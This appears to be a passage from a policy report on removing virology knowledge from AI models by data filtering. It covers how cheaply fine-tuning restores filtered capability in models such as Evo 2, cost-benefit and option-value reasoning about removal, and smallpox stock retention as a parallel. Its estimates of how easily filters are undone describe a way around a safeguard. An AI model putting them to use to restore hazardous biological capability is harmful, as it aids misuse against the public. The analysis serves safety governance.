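How quickly the model recovered depended on how closely the new virus was related to those in the fine-tuning data. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on a virus's close relatives, using one H100, a chip widely used for training AI, the model could predict that virus about as well as the harmless DNA from its original training. Recovery was much weaker when the researchers left a whole genus, the next group up from a species, out of the fine-tuning data. In one family of viruses, prediction error fell by about a fifth after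 far more training, and in another it barely changed. A developer could therefore restore the capability quickly for an outbreak of a virus with well-studied relatives, but perhaps not for an unfamiliar one.

In the mutation test, about 29 hours of fine-tuning on an H100 raised Evo 2's average correlation with laboratory results from 0.03 to 0.16. This was close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. The researchers got almost the same result without changing Evo 2, by fitting a simple formula, called a probe, to its internal activity. They concluded that the model had picked up some of the excluded knowledge indirectly. They may be right, but a probe on an ordinary language model that had never been trained on DNA reached about two-thirds of that score, so much of the signal may have had little to do with genomes. Probes also found a moderate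 signal for the severity of influenza viruses, and fine-tuning hardly improved that signal.

None of this gives a laboratory a useful tool yet. Evo 2 recovered to roughly the level of an unfiltered model, which was itself low. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call the predictions too weak for reliable misuse. The predictions are also too weak for choosing a vaccine.

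Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the vaccine researcher's question in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, then used it to predict which mutations would let SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, escape antibodies. SARS-CoV-2 was not in any of the model's training data. The model scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. EVEscape, a program built for this task, scored 0.8.

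In this case, a health agency would do better to use EVEscape than to wait for a restored Evo 2. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents another substitute, LucaVirus, which was built for virology, and notes that technical and biosafety problems had limited the use of the Evo and ESM models in that field. A developer should therefore compare how long restoring the capability would take with how long adopting another tool would take. However, Black and colleagues suggest that a single general model might handle many more tasks than a specialised program, and warn that weakening general models on viruses could hinder vaccine design in an epidemic.

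### Calculating the computing time

A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing that training requires:

C = 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, a parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the algorithm calculates the correction.

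For the *Deep Ignorance* model, P is 6.9 billion. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens therefore takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million operations, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. Full retraining uses all 550 billion tokens. A third option, between these two, is to continue training the filtered model on everything the filter removed.

The number of tokens removed is uncertain because O'Brien and colleagues counted documents instead. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens. But a long document is more likely to include two listed terms, so the true number is probably higher. The table uses an assumed figure of 55 billion tokens, a tenth of the training text.

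| Training material | Tokens | Operations | Hours on one H100 | Time on 128 H100s | Cost at $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning papers | 300 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.5 | 4 minutes | $34 |
| Removed tenth | 55 billion | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 1,560 | 12 hours | $6,300 |
| Everything | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,600 | 5 days | $63,000 |

O'Brien's team used 15,632 chip-hours for their full training run, and the other rows scale that figure down. The full training run needed about 39% more operations than the formula predicts, mainly because the software repeated some calculations to save memory. The price is the one Maiwald and colleagues used. They estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs took close to 10 hours on a slightly newer chip, so the first row is about right.

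The computation required differs by a factor of more than 1,800 between the first and last of the three options, and nobody knows exactly where between them a full recovery lies. The protein models give a hint. Maiwald and colleagues' largest model needed 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ operations to regain its lost ability to predict viral sequences, which by the same formula is 0.25% to 0.42% of its pretraining computation. The same share of the language model's training would be 1.4 to 2.3 billion tokens, which 128 chips could process in about half an hour.

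Restoring a capability can take this little computing even when the filter has removed nearly all of it. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), filtered models did only as well on biology as an unfiltered model trained with about 95% less computing. A developer could restore the capability without repeating the other 95%, because the filtered model was already trained on English, chemistry and much else that helps with learning biology.

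It is less clear how the computing needed to recover a capability grows with model size. Larger models need more in absolute terms. But Rathi and Radford, who filtered single tokens, found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grew. Both studies used small models, so a developer of a very large one can't safely extrapolate from either.

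A big company could manage even the upper limit. According to Brixi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is about 1,600 times the figure in the last row of the table. At the speed O'Brien's team achieved, 16,000 H100s would need about 47 days to repeat the whole run, at a cost of roughly $70 million. Training on a tenth of the data would take about five days.

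### The steps that computing leaves out

Before anyone starts training, someone has to notice that the model lacks something important. This may take a while if the model gives confident wrong answers, as some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models did. A planner should estimate this delay in addition to the restoration time, because the virus will be spreading in the meantime.

The developer then has to decide whether the emergency justifies the risk of restoring the capability. Its managers may want legal advice or a government's approval. If nobody has settled beforehand who decides, the decision could easily take longer than the training.

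Collecting data is quick if the developer has kept the removed documents. Most are published papers, but the collection still needs protection from theft. If the developer deleted them, it has to find them again and sort the useful ones from the rest. In either case, the old documents won't cover a new virus. Someone has to sequence its genome and measure what its mutations do, and spending more on computers won't speed up the cell growth those experiments depend on.

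The runs in the table don't cover all the work of retraining. The developer may also have to repeat some of the fine-tuning that makes a commercial model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a step O'Brien's team skipped. The developer also has to check whether the new training has made the model worse at other things. When Maiwald and colleagues restored one model's performance on viral proteins, its performance on other proteins became slightly worse. This loss was larger than the one the filter had caused, but small compared with the gain.

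Testing also takes time, and the experiments show that a quick test can mislead. A model can score well on multiple choice by spotting the longest answer. Black and colleagues' model got far better at predicting the 110 viral genomes it was fine-tuned on, but only slightly better at predicting 12 others. In Wei and colleagues' influenza experiment, the model quickly learned to predict the sequences, but its ability to judge severity hardly changed. A developer should therefore test a restored model on the task the laboratory needs, using material that was not in the new training data.

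An attacker can skip much of this. Black and colleagues point out that failure matters much less in misuse than in legitimate use, because a failed biological agent does less harm than a failed vaccine. The attacker also doesn't have to wait for approval or keep answers correct for other customers.

The next table adds up the time each step takes for two imaginary developers of a large model. One has kept the removed documents, written the tests and agreed on who decides, while the other has done none of this. The durations are invented to show the method, and a real developer would have to replace them with its own estimates.

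| Step | Prepared developer | Unprepared developer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the need | 2 days | 4 weeks |
| Deciding | 1 day | 4 weeks |
| Collecting data | 1 day | 8 weeks |
| Training | 3 days | 6 weeks |
| Testing | 7 days | 6 weeks |
| Release to the laboratory | 1 day | 2 weeks |
| Total | 15 days | 30 weeks |

Restoring the capability, from the decision to the end of testing, takes 12 days in the first case and 24 weeks in the second. If a vaccine team has to choose a design within three weeks, only the prepared developer can help.

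### Reporting a range

A developer should give a short estimate that assumes everything goes well, a middle one, and a long one that it thinks has at most about a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded. A single number would leave out most of what a decision-maker needs to know. The developer should compare the long estimate with how much warning an emergency is likely to give, because a plan for an outbreak should not depend on everything going well.

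Adding up the longest plausible time for every step usually overestimates the total, because not everything goes wrong at once and some steps can overlap. For example, a team can gather documents while managers are still deciding. In a crisis, however, delays tend to have common causes. If a pandemic keeps specialists at home, both data collection and testing will slow down.

The estimate also needs a definition of "restored." Within an hour, Evo 2 could again predict the genome of a virus with close relatives in the data, but it never matched EVEscape. The estimate needs a stated starting point too, because the delay depends heavily on whether the developer has the removed documents.

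The best way to narrow the range is to rehearse the recovery before releasing a filtered model. The developer could fine-tune a copy on the removed documents and time every step. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on how to govern biological models, argues that evaluations before release should account for what a model might gain from additional data. The rehearsal would show both how much effort an attacker needs and how soon a defender could have the capability back. The developer would have to guard the restored copy or destroy it afterwards.

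Any such estimate goes out of date as training becomes cheaper and faster. If training became ten times faster and cheaper and nothing else changed, the prepared developer's restoration time would fall from 12 days to a little over 9, and the unprepared developer's from 24 weeks to between 18 and 19. A filter's protection against an attacker who already has the right papers would shrink much more, because training is the main obstacle left. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs about $50, which would fall to about $5.

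AI agents that find documents and run tests could speed up the other steps for both attackers and defenders. A developer can also settle in advance who decides and have the tests ready, which would shorten its own delay without helping attackers.

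## Putting a value on keeping the choice open

A developer that could always restore a capability in time would lose little by removing it. If the developer can't count on that, it has to choose before knowing how the capability will be used. An outbreak could make the capability extremely useful to a vaccine laboratory, or few people with good intentions might need it and it would mainly help attackers.

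Economists worked out how to treat this kind of decision in the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied choices between preserving wild land and developing it. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) retells the argument with a redwood forest that officials can keep for recreation or open to loggers. If officials keep the forest, they can still log it in ten years, but they can't bring it back once it's logged. A standard cost-benefit analysis estimates the average future value of each plan and picks the larger. Arrow and Fisher showed that this makes logging look better than it is, because it leaves out the value of what officials will learn before they could decide again. They called this missing value quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

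Quasi-option value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, as Fisher pointed out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), so officials who don't mind risk should still take it into account. But it does require that they will learn something useful while they are still free to act on it, such as information about the forest that arrives before they cut it down.

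### The formula and an example

For an AI capability, the formula is:

Quasi-option value = E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0)

V is the net value of keeping the capability, meaning all the good it does from some future date onwards minus all the harm. Nobody knows V yet. Removing the capability has a value of zero because it is the baseline for every other outcome. E[ ] is the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and max(a, b) is the larger of a and b.

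The first term is the average result if the developer waits until it knows V, then keeps the capability if V is positive and removes it if V is negative. The second term is the average result if the developer must decide now and can only compare the average of V with zero. A choice made with more information is on average at least as good, so the difference between the terms is never negative. It is zero when V is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, because learning the exact figure would not change the decision.

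Suppose a developer must spend 1 unit now on security and user checks to keep a virology capability. Later, it will learn whether the capability is worth +10 because of an outbreak (a 30% chance) or −4 because misuse outweighs the little good it does (a 70% chance). In the second case, the developer can still remove the capability before the harm occurs. For now, assume that nobody can restore a removed capability.

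| Plan | Capability turns out to be worth +10 (30%) | Capability turns out to be worth −4 (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it for good | 9 | −5 | −0.8 |
| Keep it now and decide later | 9 | −1 | 2 |

Removal is the better of the first two plans. The third plan is better than both, because the developer gets the full benefit in the good case and takes only the initial loss in the bad one. The formula gives how much better it is than keeping the capability for good. The average of V is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4, or 0.2. If the developer can choose after learning V, it gets 10 or 0, which averages 3. The quasi-option value is therefore 3 − 0.2, or 2.8, which matches the difference between the third plan (2) and keeping the capability for good (−0.8).

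The information is worth only 2 to the developer, not 2.8, because without it the developer would have removed the capability and ended up with 0. Hanemann clarified this in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) describe quasi-option value as the value of information on condition that the decision-maker has kept the option. In *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, the OECD prefers to measure the gain from waiting against the best fixed plan, which would give 2 here.

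Adding the quasi-option value of 2.8 to the third plan's value would also be a mistake. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that quasi-option value corrects an analysis that left out the later decision, and the third plan already includes that decision. They quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action can still be the right one. If keeping the capability cost more than 3 units now, the developer should remove it even though the quasi-option value would still be 2.8.

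Fisher and Hanemann tried the method on a partly hypothetical case, a perennial wild relative of corn that grows in a mountainous part of Mexico. Breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow, but only if nobody develops the land first. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit. The expected future benefits were $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development. Even so, the quasi-option value of preservation was $0.33 billion. They concluded that development should wait unless its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

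A developer can remove only part of an AI capability, however, and Hanemann warned that some of these conclusions change when the decision-maker can choose a level in between. The developer can value each part separately. Knowledge of how to evade DNA screening has so little protective use that V is almost certainly negative, and keeping the choice open is worth almost nothing. Keeping the choice open is worth much more for general methods of virus engineering, where V could easily be positive or negative.

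### When removal can be undone

Now suppose that the developer can restore a removed capability at a cost of c. If it removes the capability now, it pays nothing until an outbreak makes the capability worth restoring. The expected value of removal rises from 0 to:

0.3 × (10 − c)

When c is below about 3.33, this is greater than 2, the value of keeping the capability and deciding later. Removal is then the better choice because the developer does not have to guard a capability it will probably never need.

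The cost c has to include the harm done while the laboratory waits, as well as the price of computing. A developer that could restore the capability in 12 days might have a low c even if it paid heavily for speed. If the delay alone halved the benefit, c would be at least 5 and removal would be worth at most 1.5. If restoration came too late to help, nobody would restore the capability, and the value of removal would fall back to 0.

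Preparing in advance to restore the capability lowers c, which makes removal more attractive, but the developer should subtract the cost of preparing from the value of removal.

### When keeping the capability risks a leak

In the original example, the developer could always limit its losses by removing the capability later. This is no longer true if someone steals the model's weights or an attacker extracts a usable method in the meantime. Let q be the probability of such a leak before the later decision, and L the additional loss it would cause. Keeping the capability and deciding later is then worth:

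2 − q × L

If removal is permanent and therefore worth 0, it is better than keeping the capability once qL exceeds 2. With a 1% chance of a leak, the developer should remove the capability if L is more than 200, which is 20 times what the capability would be worth in an outbreak. With a 10% chance, the developer should remove it if L is more than 20.

The two changes also interact. If the developer can restore the capability at a cost of 5, removal is worth 1.5, and keeping the capability is better only while qL is below 0.5, so the developer should tolerate only a quarter as much risk from a leak as it would if removal were permanent.

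### Irreversible harm on both sides

The argument favours preserving the redwood forest because only logging is irreversible. An AI developer could do irreversible harm by either keeping a dangerous capability or removing it. Leaked knowledge can't be taken back, and restoring a capability later doesn't help people who have already died waiting for a vaccine.

Sunstein argues that the word "irreversible" is little help in deciding such cases. Every decision is irreversible in some sense, because nobody can relive an afternoon, so it is more useful to ask how hard it would be to get back to where one started. The harm also has to be serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it hardly calls for special precautions. A precaution can also cause irreversible harm, as when a country replaces some fossil fuels with nuclear power.

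Climate economists have studied this problem. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes two opposing reasons for caution. A government may want to emit less now in case warming proves severe and irreversible, but it may also want to spend less on pollution controls now in case warming proves mild and it can't recover the money. Keeping a dangerous AI capability resembles continuing to emit, and removing it resembles spending on pollution controls, since the developer gives something up to avoid a danger that may prove small.

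Even if greenhouse gases are permanent, the prospect of better information does not necessarily justify greater cuts. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet the known conditions that would guarantee greater cuts. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1998) reports that simulations by Ulph and Ulph produced higher emissions when governments expected to learn more. It also reports that, in a numerical model of Kolstad's, irreversible spending reduced investment in pollution controls, while irreversible gases did not increase it.

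Narain and Fisher reached roughly the opposite result. They defined irreversibility differently and assumed that a catastrophe becomes more likely as gas accumulates, so cutting emissions reduces the risk. In their model, the permanence of the gases mattered more than the permanence of the spending. Their assumption about catastrophe fits the AI case fairly well, since a developer can make a leak less likely by keeping fewer copies of a dangerous model, or none.

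According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when information comes quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and the climate could soon pass a dangerous threshold. Empirical work on climate has generally favoured early action. The relevant speeds may be quite different for AI, so this doesn't show that developers should remove dangerous capabilities early. A developer might learn within months whether its safeguards are holding, but wait decades to find out whether a severe pandemic will make the capability essential.

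The value of waiting also depends on how the developer learns. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives whatever one decides from information that comes only from taking the irreversible step, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. Quasi-option value is a reason to postpone the step if the information will arrive anyway, but if it comes only from acting, there is a stronger case for taking at least a small step. Health agencies will detect a new virus whether or not a developer has removed virology from its model. But the developer may not find out how much vaccine laboratories rely on the capability until it removes it. It could learn this by removing the capability from one model and keeping another that still has it.

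The same reasoning supports caution about releasing a capability. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology whose spread nobody can reverse. In the model, a company learns about the technology's dangers partly by expanding its use and partly by letting time pass. The paper proves that a regulator who doesn't know what the company will learn gets the best worst-case guarantee by limiting how fast the technology can spread and adjusting that limit as evidence comes in. Expanding slowly preserves the option to stop. This favours giving a dangerous biology capability to a few users first, provided that having fewer users reduces the chance of a leak.

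### Invented probabilities

The most obvious objection to the worked example is that its numbers are made up. No one has measured the chance that a particular AI capability will be decisive in an outbreak, and a precise answer based on guesses can look more scientific than it is.

A break-even analysis avoids some of this difficulty. The developer works out how far each number would have to change to alter the decision, instead of estimating the number itself. The next table does this for the original example, changing one number at a time.

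| Uncertain number | Value in the example | Keeping and deciding later beats removal if the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the capability is needed | 30% | Above 10% |
| Value if needed | 10 | Above 3.33 |
| Cost of keeping it now | 1 | Below 3 |
| Cost of restoring it after removal (c) | Restoration impossible | Above 3.33 |
| Expected loss from a leak (qL) | 0 | Below 2 |

People who disagree about whether the chance of need is 15% or 50% can still agree on what to do, as long as they accept the other numbers. If their estimates are 5% and 15%, the choice depends on who is right, so the chance of need is the question to investigate. The table is less reliable when several numbers are wrong at once. With a 15% chance of need, for example, keeping is worth only 0.5, and a much smaller risk of a leak would be enough to make removal the better choice.

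Another reason not to worry much about calculating quasi-option value precisely is that other uncertainties may matter more. OECD describes a study of Costa Rica's tropical forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of value, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. OECD found few other studies to compare it with. If ordinary questions of value also matter more for AI, a developer would do better to find out what vaccine laboratories would lose than to refine the formula.

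### Needs that nobody has listed

Calculating an expected value requires a list of the situations that might arise. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that decision theory deals with "known unknowns" and leaves out possibilities that the decision-maker has not thought of. A developer that lists only influenza, coronaviruses and smallpox will not count the capability's value in fighting a disease that nobody has discovered.

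The developer can add a line for needs it hasn't thought of and use the break-even test to find how likely they would have to be. Even if every listed need turned out to be worthless, a 10% chance of an unlisted need worth 10 would be enough to justify keeping the capability. But the developer then has to add a line for unlisted kinds of misuse too. People tend to imagine unexpected cures if they favour keeping a capability and unexpected weapons if they favour removing it, but they should count both.

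### When the harm comes before the lesson

Strangely, the value of keeping the capability and deciding later would still be 2 if the bad outcome were worth −400 instead of −4, because the developer in the example always discovers the danger and removes the capability before any harm occurs.

This assumption is optimistic, because a developer may not learn that its model can help someone make a weapon until someone uses the weapon. Suppose that in a fraction f of the bad cases, the harm occurs before the developer can act. The value of keeping then falls by 0.7 × f multiplied by the size of the harm. If the harm is 4, keeping is still better than removal until f exceeds about 71%, but if the harm is 400, removal is better even when f is only 1%.

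The developer also has to be willing to remove the capability later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies how companies decide when to adopt AI, cites earlier work for the point that not every decision made in stages is a real option. Such an option requires a credible right to act later, a limit to the possible loss and a real decision still to make. A developer might put off removal if a large customer depended on the capability. Cases in which the developer learned of the danger in time but did nothing therefore also count towards f.

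### Catastrophes

The method is harder to apply when a leak could kill millions of people, because L has no obvious limit. If L is 10,000 units, keeping a capability that nobody could restore once removed is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 0.02%. The decision may depend on whether that chance is 0.01% or 0.03%, and no one can reliably estimate such a small probability from experience.

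In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein argues for special precautions against worst cases, partly because people underestimate how much a catastrophic loss adds to the expected harm. This is a good argument for removal when the worst case is a weapon made with a stolen model. But a natural pandemic could also kill millions, and if the capability would help to stop one, the benefit of 10 in the example may be far too low. If the capability would be worth 1,000 in a pandemic and the chance of need were still 30%, keeping it would be worthwhile until qL reached 299.

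The risks of catastrophe from keeping the capability and from removing it don't simply cancel out, though. The developer needs to ask how much the capability would add to other defences against a pandemic, and how much a leaked model would add to what attackers could already do. An attack that ended civilisation would also differ from a pandemic that people survived, because nobody would be left to use what was learned by waiting. Narain and Fisher make this point about their own model, in which utility falls to zero forever after a climate catastrophe, so information that arrives with the catastrophe is no reason to delay.

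### Different people gain and lose

The example adds all benefits and harms together as if they happened to one person, but a company may earn money from a capability while people in another country bear the risk of a leak. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for this by letting the company ignore some of the harm it does to others or receive an outsized share of the gains.

If a company received all the benefits in the example but bore only 1% of the loss from a leak, it would want to keep the capability until qL reached 200, although the limit for society as a whole would still be 2. The company could therefore apply the method correctly and still make a very bad decision. A government can correct this by requiring the company to count the whole loss, but it must then decide how to weigh a small risk to everyone against a large benefit to people threatened by a particular disease. A separate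 calculation for each group would at least show who bears the risk of keeping the option and who benefits from it.

Some losses may also be hard to measure in a single unit. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) describes a second meaning of the term, from environmental ethics, which concerns losses that differ in kind, such as the extinction of a species. People don't think of a species as equivalent to a sum of money, even if they would pay to save it. Similarly, someone who thinks that a company has no right to expose strangers to a risk of death for its customers' convenience may reject the calculation even if it favours keeping the capability. The calculation can't settle that objection, but it can show how much protective work would be lost if the capability were removed because of it.

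### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Experts sometimes disagree so much that even a range of probabilities would be arbitrary. Researchers call this deep uncertainty and have developed decision rules for it. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes two. The max-min rule is to choose the plan whose worst result is least bad. According to the review, this is often too conservative. The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better the decision-maker could have done in a given situation if it had known the truth.

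This table lists the regrets for the worked example with a possible leak, again assuming that removal is permanent. It omits the case where a leak coincides with an outbreak, because that case never produces the largest regret for either plan.

| Situation | Result of removing now | Result of keeping and deciding later | Regret after removing | Regret after keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, no leak | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
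| Not needed, no leak | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Not needed, leak | 0 | −1 − L | 0 | 1 + L |

Under the max-min rule, the developer removes the capability however small L is, because removal can never do worse than 0. Under minimax regret, it keeps the capability if L is below 8 and removes it if L is above 8. A developer that trusted its estimate of a 1% chance of a leak would keep the capability for any L up to 200. The threshold is much lower under minimax regret because that rule ignores how unlikely a leak is. The result also depends on which situations the table lists, so the rule doesn't solve the problem of unlisted needs.

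*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to climate policies, using 100 model structures drawn from published research. Accounting for disagreement among the models favoured faster emissions cuts. For AI, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making, a related approach in which planners look for policies that still work when their assumptions fail.

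Dominitz and Manski doubt that any decision rule is best in all circumstances, but they report near-universal agreement that a decision-maker should reject any plan that is never better than another and sometimes worse. In the example, this rules out keeping the capability for good, since keeping it and deciding later gives the same result if the capability is needed and a better one if it isn't. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require estimating any probabilities, as long as reviewing the decision takes little time and money. A developer that keeps a dangerous capability should therefore set a review date and say in advance what evidence would lead it to remove the capability.

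## Checking the reasoning against smallpox stocks and paused virus research

Governments have faced similar choices about viruses. For more than 30 years, they have argued over whether to destroy the last known stocks of smallpox virus. From 2014 to 2017, the United States stopped paying for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. Destroying the stocks would resemble capability removal, while a funding pause is closer to a permission limit because scientists keep their samples and skills and can start again when the money returns.

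### Three decades of postponement

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century (Asher, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, 2026). A vaccination campaign ended its natural spread in 1977. In 1978, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died after catching smallpox at a university where a laboratory was studying the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980 and asked laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. By 1984, the only known stocks were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. In 1994, Russia moved the Moscow stocks to Vector, a research centre at Koltsovo in Siberia.

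WHO first planned to dispose of both stocks in 1993, according to Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox*. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, later chose June 1999 as the disposal date. In May 1999, it let the two laboratories keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). When the research was running late, the Assembly extended the "temporary" retention in a 2002 resolution, also titled *Smallpox eradication*.

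In 2011, the Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should go but set no date. The United States wanted more time to develop vaccines and drugs, and CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition* counted 27 countries behind it and only seven behind Iran, which led the opposition. In 2024, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus. It plans to review the matter in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. (Variola is the virus that causes smallpox.)

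WHO is supposed to inspect both sites every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to Koltsovo between February 2019 and October 2023, although a gas explosion damaged a building there in September 2019. Russian officials said the explosion released nothing dangerous. Inspectors returned to Koltsovo in November 2025 and went to Atlanta in April 2026, where they found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026).

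The United States had already left WHO on January 22, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). In a letter released by Senator Kaine's office, senators warned that the country had lost its say in how WHO oversees both stocks. They added that CDC staff used to take part in inspections of the Russian stock.

### The case for each side

At a WHO meeting in January 2024, the American representative argued that smallpox was still a threat because so few people were immune. The United States would accept destroying the virus stocks only once the world could respond well to an outbreak and no longer needed the virus to develop medical products. Russia also wanted to continue research with the virus, to develop drugs that attack it in different ways. Thailand repeated its long-standing demand that the stocks be destroyed. Until then, it wanted the countries that supported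 keeping the virus to pay for giving developing countries cheap access to the resulting vaccines and drugs. WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024) sets out these positions.

The other main argument for destruction is that no laboratory is perfectly safe. An accident or theft could bring back a disease to which most people now have no immunity. Supporters of destruction also doubt that the remaining research justifies this risk, and WHO's advisers have partly agreed. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that in 2018 most of the advisers saw no need for live virus to develop safer vaccines, beyond studies already approved. They were split over diagnostic tests, and most thought that developing new drugs still required live virus.

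People who want to keep the virus argue that destroying the official stocks would not destroy every sample. In June 2014, workers at an American facility found 16 old vials that seemed to contain smallpox virus. Six did, and all six samples were still viable. One was a previously unrecorded strain. WHO staff watched the laboratory destroy them. The discovery also supports the case for destroying the stocks, because it shows that even a well-funded government can lose track of what it holds.

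No escape is known from the two repositories since 1984. Even if the chance of an escape had been 7% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no escapes in 42 years. Few people would think the real risk is that high, but a much smaller yearly risk would still matter for a disaster on this scale, and a good record can't rule out a risk that small.

### What the live virus contributed

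The best-known result of smallpox research is tecovirimat, which in 2018 became the first drug approved for the disease. Researchers found it by testing compounds on milder relatives of the smallpox virus. They couldn't infect people with smallpox to test it, so American regulators relied on trials in animals infected with related viruses and safety tests in healthy volunteers. Work with live smallpox virus was secondary, and served mainly to confirm in the laboratory that the drug also worked against it. Much the same is true of brincidofovir, which American regulators approved in 2021.

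Without the stocks, both drugs would probably still exist, but doctors would be less sure that they worked against smallpox itself.

The vaccines depend even less on the stocks. They contain vaccinia, a related virus, and their makers used live variola mainly to check that antibodies from vaccinated people could block it. WHO estimated in 2019 that countries held 600 to 700 million doses of smallpox vaccine. Laboratories can do much of the work on diagnostics with DNA fragments or related viruses. In 2024, WHO's advisers wanted work on rapid tests to continue with as little live variola as possible.

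The research became unexpectedly useful in 2022, when mpox, a disease caused by a related virus, spread around the world. By July 2026, 145 countries and territories had reported 190,683 confirmed cases and 529 deaths, according to WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026). Many countries used smallpox vaccines against mpox. The head of WHO's emergencies programme told the January 2024 meeting that WHO had been under pressure in 2019 to cut back its work on this family of viruses, when most people saw no threat from them. In his view, the specialists and laboratories that survived that pressure made an effective response possible.

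This supports keeping expertise and research going for needs that nobody can predict. It gives weaker support for keeping live smallpox virus, since neither the vaccines nor the specialists' knowledge of mpox came mainly from the stocks in Atlanta and Koltsovo. At the same meeting, Switzerland asked for WHO to discuss the two subjects separately in future. They are still linked, because much of the work was funded out of fear of smallpox, and a government that had destroyed its stocks might have found it harder to justify the laboratories.

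The European Union and the United Kingdom approved tecovirimat for mpox in 2022, before large trials in patients. Dagens' *Smallpox eradication left an immunity gap, scientists warn* reports that the drug was safe but did not speed recovery in an international trial led by the University of California, San Francisco, and that a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had a similar result. In the Congolese trial, about 1.7% of patients died whether or not they received the drug. The usual death rate in the country was at least 3.6%, so good hospital care may have helped more than the drug did.

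These results don't prove that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox. Mpox and smallpox are different diseases, and the animals in the earlier experiments received treatment sooner than many patients do. But the drug is the most prominent product of the research, and its value in an emergency is now much less certain than it looked in 2018. WHO also reported in 2025 that the mpox virus had developed resistance in rare cases of long treatment.

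The same report lists NIOCH-14, a Russian drug from Vector, as a second approved treatment, but the body converts it into tecovirimat, so a virus that resisted one would probably resist the other. Brincidofovir works differently, but there is little evidence of how it performs in patients. British doctors gave it to three people with mpox and stopped each time because of abnormal liver tests. The advisers therefore have a reasonable case for wanting more drugs, although decades of access to the virus have not yet produced one shown to work in patients.

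The benefits were also uneven. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, low-income countries had far less access to vaccines, tests and drugs than rich ones. A global stockpile of mpox vaccine opened to all countries only in 2026.

### How horsepox changed both arguments

In 2016, WHO's advisers learned that a Canadian team had used manufactured DNA to build horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that no longer seems to exist in nature. The work cost about $100,000, according to a 2024 podcast transcript on Podchaser. The researchers hoped to develop a better smallpox vaccine, but their work raised the question of whether someone could make smallpox the same way, since its genetic sequence is public. An expert group had already advised WHO in 2015 that such technology had increased the risk of smallpox returning.

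Before this, destroying the stocks would have come close to eliminating the virus permanently, apart from any forgotten or hidden samples. Afterwards, destroying them could no longer guarantee that. People who wanted to keep the virus concluded that the world would need vaccines and drugs whatever happened to the stocks in Atlanta and Koltsovo, so research should continue.

But the same experiment also meant that less would be lost by destroying the stocks, if scientists could rebuild the virus in an emergency. Supporters of destruction could now argue that governments were running a constant risk of accident and theft to preserve something they could get back.

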